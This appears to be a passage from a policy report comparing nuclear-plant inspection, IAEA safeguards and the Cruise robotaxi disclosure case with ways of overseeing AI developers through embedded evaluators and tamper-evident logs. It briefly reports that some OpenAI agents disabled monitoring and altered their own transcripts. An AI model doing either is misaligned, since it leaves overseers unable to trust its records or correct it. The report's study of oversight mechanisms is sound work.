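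Companies disputed what "unfettered" access meant. One wanted to escort inspectors and argued that a short wait for an escort outside working hours didn't break the rule. NRC regional offices were concerned, so the agency's lawyers issued guidance on what the phrase meant. The NRC told critics worried about trade secrets that federal employees must keep them confidential and that it checks every inspection report for them before publication. AI companies raise the same worry about embedded evaluators, but at a nuclear plant the regulator decides what to remove from reports.

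An inspector who spends years at one plant may start to see things the way its managers do. Inspectors also live nearby, so the managers may be their neighbours. The NRC therefore limits how long they can stay. In September 2025 the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) raised the limit from seven years to ten because the agency was struggling to fill the posts. When he voted on the proposal, Hanson (2025) acknowledged in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that moving house every few years is hard on families.

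The longer limit may keep experienced people in the job, but it weakens the main protection against inspectors getting too close to the plant. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) had investigated inconsistent guidance on inspectors' postings and objectivity that year. The NRC's own measure of inspectors' objectivity, based on how varied their experience is, got the worst rating in 2025. The agency blamed the government shutdown and expected the rating to recover. Seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed.

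### Fewer hours of inspection

On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted for changes to its routine inspections. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security, they would cut inspection hours by 38%, from 2,012 a year at a typical site with two reactors to about 1,250. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says both resident inspectors will stay at each plant, but the agency will do some inspections remotely when documents and interviews are enough.

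In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff based their case on a fall of about 60% since 2000 in the number of events that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage. Emergency reactor shutdowns are also roughly half as common as they were in the programme's first five years. The staff also looked for inspections that rarely found anything. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC dropped five inspection procedures and moved their most important parts into others. The NRC also directed its staff to carry out a large engineering inspection every three years instead of every year.

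This is a reasonable way to save money if plants have become safer for reasons unrelated to inspection. But plants may have few problems because they are inspected, and the data can't easily distinguish the two explanations. The staff recognise that inspections have value even when they find nothing.

The count of minor findings is an especially poor guide. Between 2015 and 2020, the number of problems that inspectors identified fell much more sharply than the number that came to light by affecting the plant. NRC staff partly attributed this to changes in how inspectors decided whether a problem was worth recording. They now want a clearer threshold, which will also reduce the number of recorded findings. At least one staff member formally objected to the new screening process, but the NRC hasn't published the objection.

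In a letter of 18 September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its recent changes on safety and independent oversight. Ten days later GAO, Congress's auditor, published *Nuclear Power*, which called on the NRC to assess its workforce needs better. The NRC expects many more applications for new kinds of reactor, and these will compete for the same experts.

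### Reports by telephone and in writing

Plants also have to report certain events themselves, by telephoning the NRC within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. They must call within an hour of declaring an emergency, and usually within four hours of an unplanned emergency shutdown. For most significant events, they must also send a written report within 60 days.

The written report must be much fuller than the "short and plain statement" California asks of AI developers. It must describe what happened and when, which parts failed and why, what the operators did, how serious the consequences were or could have been, what the plant will do to prevent a repeat, and any similar past events there. The NRC can ask for more information, and it publishes the reports with the plant's name, so plants don't get the anonymity that NASA gives pilots.

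The most useful feature of these rules is that they require reports even when nobody has been hurt. A plant must report a condition that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job, even if the system wasn't needed at the time. A similar rule for AI would have covered the OpenAI agents that disabled monitoring, without anyone having to decide whether disabling it "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe.

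Plants file a few hundred written reports a year. Analysts use them to calculate how likely core damage would have been in each event if other equipment had also failed. If that probability is at least one in a million, the event counts as a "precursor", and the number of precursors has fallen by 60%. If several plants might share a problem, the NRC sends them all a notice, and for serious problems it can demand a reply.

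After Three Mile Island, the NRC also created an office to study operating experience across all plants. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson, the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer who had waited nine months for a reply to his analysis.

AI companies couldn't copy the calculation today, because nobody has data on agents comparable to engineers' data on how often pumps and valves fail. But nuclear engineers also estimated risks with imperfect data. A government study published in the mid-1970s estimated the risk of small leaks. The President's Commission worked out from it that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected by 1979, but the NRC had made no systematic use of the study.

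### The industry's own reviewers

The companies that run American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 because they saw that one badly run plant might force every plant to close. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of its own staff and people from rival plants to spend a couple of weeks at each plant. They watch people work, interview them, read records and rate the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The report goes to the company and stays confidential. Rees described annual meetings where chief executives learned one another's ratings, and those with poor ratings had to sit among peers who knew about them. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the plants' operators, takes the ratings into account when setting premiums.

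The case for keeping the reports secret is that people speak more freely. A shift supervisor might tell a visitor from another plant that the maintenance manager ignores complaints, but not if a lawyer or an anti-nuclear campaigner could read the comment a month later. Companies would also argue over the wording of public reports.

INPO has used its position forcefully at least once. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president thought the company's recovery plan was inadequate and wrote a scathing letter to its directors, and the company's top two executives soon left. A reviewer who depended on the company's goodwill probably wouldn't have written that letter. INPO could because it answered to the whole industry, which had a lot to lose from Peach Bottom.

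The case against secrecy is that the public has to take all this on trust. INPO's members pay for it, and it can't order a plant to close. The NRC's staff can read INPO's reports but generally don't keep copies. A campaign group sued for some reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them. The judges reasoned that companies would stop volunteering information if the government published it. AI developers that volunteer transcripts to an American agency would probably make the same argument.

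### The hole in the reactor lid

In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor found a hole in it about the size of a football. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked pipe fitting and, over several years, eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick held back the reactor's pressure. The NRC later estimated that the plant's defects had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over a year, or 6,000 times the threshold for a precursor.

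There had been plenty of signs. Rust was clogging the filters of the plant's radiation monitors, and by 1999 workers sometimes had to change the filters every other day instead of every month. A photograph taken during the 2000 refuelling shutdown shows reddish deposits running down from the lid.

INPO's reviews didn't prevent this. Because they are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell whether the reviewers missed the corrosion or wrote something the company ignored. Only the first failure would mean that INPO needed better readers.

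But the NRC, whose inspection reports are public, did no better. Congress's auditors found in 2004 that its inspectors, who had access to the records at the plant, knew about the boric acid but didn't recognise how serious it was. The NRC had rated the plant a good performer, so it gave the plant less attention.

In autumn 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year so workers could look for cracks. The plant's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its next refuelling stop in the spring, and gave the NRC misleading information about its past inspections of the lid. They compromised on a shutdown date of 16 February. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. FirstEnergy eventually paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and $28 million to settle a criminal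 case, and juries convicted two former employees of misleading the agency.

The NRC, the public regulator, also missed the corrosion, so the case is weak evidence that secrecy makes reviewers miss things. It is much stronger evidence that secrecy makes their mistakes harder to learn from. The inspector general, Congress and its auditors all examined the NRC's part and published what they found, but nobody did the same for INPO.

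It also makes one item in the NRC's 2026 cuts look unwise. The agency's staff recommended spending fewer hours inspecting for boric acid corrosion, because of the industry's performance and inspectors' answers to a survey. The NRC had also paid less attention to Davis-Besse because of good past performance. Plants have replaced many of the vulnerable lids since 2002, however, so the cut may be safe.

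### Cameras between governments that don't trust each other

Under the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments aren't secretly taking uranium or plutonium from civilian plants. Its job is harder than the NRC's because the government it is checking may be hostile, and owns or controls the plant.

IAEA inspectors compare a plant's accounts with their own measurements. Between visits, the agency relies on seals and more than a thousand cameras. A seal makes it very hard to open a container of fuel without leaving a trace. The cameras sit in sealed housings and sign each picture digitally, so that a later alteration would show. Many plants send encrypted data straight to the IAEA in Vienna, where software picks out the pictures that show movement and inspectors review them.

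The agency has also had to deal with trade secrets. Companies that enrich uranium didn't want foreigners to study their centrifuges, but inspectors needed to know that nobody had rearranged the pipes to make material for a bomb. In the early 1980s several governments agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours of a request, which is too little time to undo an illicit change. In return, the inspectors follow an agreed route and don't study the machines closely.

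AI companies and evaluators could adopt both ideas. Some of OpenAI's agents altered their own transcripts. Signing each log entry as it is made, on a machine the agents can't reach, would expose such changes. Evaluators could also have the right to see a random sample of the previous day's transcripts within two hours, before anyone could edit them.

Inspectors can't use signed records unless they can get them, as the IAEA found in Iran. In February 2021 Iran let some of the agency's cameras keep running but kept the recordings, offering to release them if the United States lifted its sanctions. The two sides never reached a deal. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras, and the IAEA has said it can't fully reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made in the meantime. AI developers similarly hold their own transcripts, although some have been much more willing than Iran to share them.

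The comparison with AI is limited, because no camera or seal can show what an AI agent was trying to do. A camera above a pool of used fuel only has to show whether anything moved. The IAEA also knows roughly how much plutonium a bomb takes, and uses 8 kilograms as its benchmark.

### Who appoints, who pays and who can order a stop

| Readers | Who appoints them | Who pays | Who can order a stop |
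|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | The NRC | The government, which recovers much of the cost from plants through fees | The NRC |
| INPO's reviewers | INPO | The companies that run the plants | Only the company, under pressure from its peers and insurer |
| IAEA inspectors | The IAEA, though a government can reject individuals | Member governments | Nobody at the IAEA, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council |
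| Embedded evaluators at AI companies | The evaluators' own organisations, which the company chooses | Varies; donors pay for METR | Only the company |

The NRC is more independent of the companies it inspects than METR is of Anthropic, even though nuclear companies pay for much of their own inspection and METR takes no money from Anthropic. A plant has to pay its fees whatever the inspectors find, and it can't make them leave, as Anthropic could with METR.

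A resident inspector who sees a serious problem calls the regional office, and the NRC can then order the plant to shut down immediately, as it did at Peach Bottom. An evaluator embedded in an AI company who finds something equally serious can tell the company and, if the contract allows, the public. But the power to order a shutdown made little difference at Davis-Besse, where the NRC had an order ready and negotiated instead.

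Rotation would work differently in AI. The NRC can move an inspector among more than 50 sites, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Several of them are in the San Francisco area, where an inspector could change companies and keep the same home and social circle. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues proposed for auditors might do more than rotation to keep inspectors independent.

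The NRC's inspectors also have a legal advantage that would be hard to copy. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. When a critic cited that case against the resident inspectors, the NRC answered that every company with a licence or permit had consented in advance to lawful inspections. AI developers need no such licence, so an inspector might need a warrant to enter a developer's offices if the developer refused. Congress could create a licence and make inspection a condition of it.

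## What did driverless cars show about records that companies hold back?

AI developers need no licence to run a model, but a company needs a permit to run driverless cars in California. On 24 October 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). Three weeks earlier, a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The DMV said Cruise had not told it about the dragging.

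Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong, then filed the firm's report with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors.

### What the car recorded

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

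Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found that just before the impact the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg. The leg was bent towards the next lane, so the software concluded that the collision was on the car's side and pulled the car over. If it had recognised a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop. One of the car's cameras recorded her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software did not recognise them.

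Cruise had a 14-second clip within minutes, but it ended before the dragging. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, some of which showed a trail of blood. A 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify anyone at Cruise until 6:28 because it was waiting for the rest of the car's data.

An engineer, Matt Wood, found out sooner that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. He deduced this from other data at 3:45 a.m. and posted it in a chat channel with 77 people. More than 100 employees had heard about it before Cruise briefed any officials.

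Fortune (2024) reported that the lawyers never established exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff saw that evening. In notes from an earlier internal interview, one operator described bumps that people could see and hear. The lawyers learned of two such operators only after Cruise had cut its workforce in December, and neither gave them an interview.

### What Cruise showed to whom

Cruise's staff planned to show officials the 45-second video and answer their questions, without bringing up the dragging themselves. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety nationally, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates the state's taxi-like services.

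| Audience | Briefing on 3 October | What Cruise showed |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Morning | The full video, over a poor connection |
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m. | A video that cut out or stopped before the dragging, then a full copy at 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV and highway patrol | 11:30 a.m. | Disputed; a full copy on 13 October |
| Public Utilities Commission | About 12:30 p.m., by phone | Nothing that day; a full copy on 19 October |
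| City transport agency, police and fire department | 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times |
| Reporters | From the night before | A clip without the dragging |

The city officials noticed the movement at once and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Cruise said yes. One Cruise employee, who was also watching the video for the first time, compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning".

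Cruise had prepared for the same question from NHTSA. Notes from the preparatory meeting record a company lawyer's view that the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly". NHTSA's staff didn't ask about it, probably because they hadn't seen it, and Cruise's staff didn't mention it. But the company sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the dragging.

Cruise's written reports were worse. NHTSA's form asks for an account of what happened before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's first report left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it didn't know about the dragging, and nobody who reviewed the draft suggested adding it. For the next report, due ten days after the crash, he asked colleagues for any updates, particularly on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, referring to her condition, and the paralegal told NHTSA that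 there were no updates at all.

NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise. It might have believed the reports if it had received only the text.

### How the DMV found out

According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the footage Cruise showed the department on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. The department learned only from another government agency, which it didn't name, that the car had moved again.

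Most of the Cruise employees at the briefing remembered Wood playing the full video, with connection problems, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic search of Wood's computer couldn't settle the matter. Quinn Emanuel thought that he had probably played the full video but that the officials may well have been unable to see the dragging, which Cruise hadn't told them about.

On 6 October Forbes reported the dragging, citing a San Francisco politician. Four days later the DMV asked for footage from nine cameras, from a minute before the collision until police had the car disabled. On 13 October Cruise instead showed a longer video from six cameras. It left out the low front views that showed the impact and the later movement most clearly. An official objected that this was not the video they had seen before, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second version that day.

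The DMV was lucky that Cruise had briefed several public bodies and that those bodies talked to one another. An AI developer that briefs regulators separately, under confidentiality rules that stop them from sharing what they were told, could give each a different impression without telling an outright lie.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead them?

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Senior staff had concentrated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision.

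The law firm was working for both Cruise and GM, and it didn't interview any of the regulators. Smith (2024) noticed that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's discussions, which might have been revealing because GM had pressed Cruise to disclose the dragging in its third report to NHTSA.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the more serious charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion, though it doesn't prove that particular employees planned a deception, because a company may admit a charge partly to avoid a trial.

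The internal investigation was still useful. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for carrying it out and publishing the findings, and nobody outside the company could have reconstructed the night in such detail without its messages. Readers can reasonably rely on the investigation's timeline more than on its conclusion about intent.

### What it cost

| Authority | Action | Date |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Suspended permits for driverless testing and public service | October 2023 |
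| NHTSA | Opened an investigation, after which Cruise recalled 950 vehicles' driving systems | October–November 2023 |
| Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty, after Cruise had offered $75,000 | June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting | September 2024 |
| Justice Department | $500,000 fine, with prosecution deferred for three years | November 2024 |

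The penalties came to about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only reason. But by then Cruise had lost its chief executive, its driverless service in California and about a quarter of its staff.

The suspension did far more damage than the fines, and the DMV didn't have to go to court first. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would have stayed in force in the meantime. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists misrepresentation of safety information as one of the legal grounds, alongside the danger from the cars. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. To get its permits back, it had to explain, among other things, why it hadn't shared complete data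 at the start.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to report its mileage, software updates, known traffic violations and safety measurements to the federal regulator every 90 days. Cruise also reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA first ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving in 2021. The order covers carmakers, software suppliers and robotaxi operators that NHTSA names on a list. It applies to fully automated driving and to systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

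The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and relaxed several requirements.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Within one day, with an update on the tenth | Within five days |
| Several companies involved in one crash | Each reports | One report is enough unless another company has materially different information |
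| Minor crashes in automated cars | Monthly | Monthly, except when another vehicle hits the car and the damage is $1,000 or less |

Serious crashes include any in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says NHTSA's changes aim to simplify reporting and focus it on critical safety information. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes the agency's chief counsel as saying the changes would help companies spend less time on unnecessary process.

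Five days seems a reasonable limit for a written account. Cruise met the one-day deadline with a report that left out the most important fact, and a few more days might have helped the paralegal find someone who knew it. But investigators may need the video much sooner.

The order's best feature is its definition of "notice". A news story or an unverified complaint is enough to start the reporting period, so a company can't delay its report until it has finished its own inquiry. Companies that report late or untruthfully risk fines of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

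NHTSA publishes most of each report, but companies can ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The narrative matters most, because a truthful report would have mentioned the dragging there. In 2025 Tesla routinely asked NHTSA to keep its narratives confidential, while Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, allowed its narratives to be published.

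The reports have led to investigations. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining about 2.4 million Teslas after four reported crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In August 2025 it opened an inquiry into Tesla's reporting because some reports had arrived months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

The reports are also incomplete. NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise over four incidents, two of which it had learned about only from social media. That may be because the order covers crashes but not near misses.

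The order runs until April 2028. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for another three years. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work.

### Recorders and inspectors elsewhere

Many countries in Europe and Asia, but not the United States, apply United Nations rules on what some cars must record. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The car must log when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Regulation 160 covers a separate crash recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and braking from about the last five seconds before an impact. The EU has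 required one in all new cars since July 2024.

Like flight recorders, these devices record a fixed set of data, but the first was designed mainly to show whether the person or the system was driving. In the San Francisco crash, it would have recorded a collision and then an attempt to pull over, but not the woman under the car. Investigators would still have needed the company's video. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving in general and sent it for a vote in June.

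Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with companies that withhold information. It lets the government demand information and interviews from the company responsible for a self-driving car, and makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information. Penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured, and senior managers can be personally liable. The Act also creates inspectors who can enter premises and take evidence to find out why an incident happened, without assigning blame. Most of this is not yet in operation. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with pilots of taxi and bus services before then.

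### A permit without a copy of the record

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit 11 days after receiving the full video. California's attorney general had no permit to suspend after the Hugging Face attack, and sued OpenAI in November 2026 instead. The European Commission can restrict an AI model on the market, but it normally has to open proceedings first.

The permit gave the DMV the power to act, but the evidence it needed was on Cruise's computers. San Francisco's police had a chance to secure that evidence on the first night by impounding the car. They let Cruise take the car away in return for a copy of the 14-second clip.

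A regulator that issues permits could require companies to automatically send it the full recording of any serious crash when their own staff receive it. Limiting this to serious crashes would keep the volume manageable and prevent officials from watching most passers-by. Cruise's cars already gave crash video priority over other data, and the 45-second file was ready more than nine hours before the DMV's briefing began.
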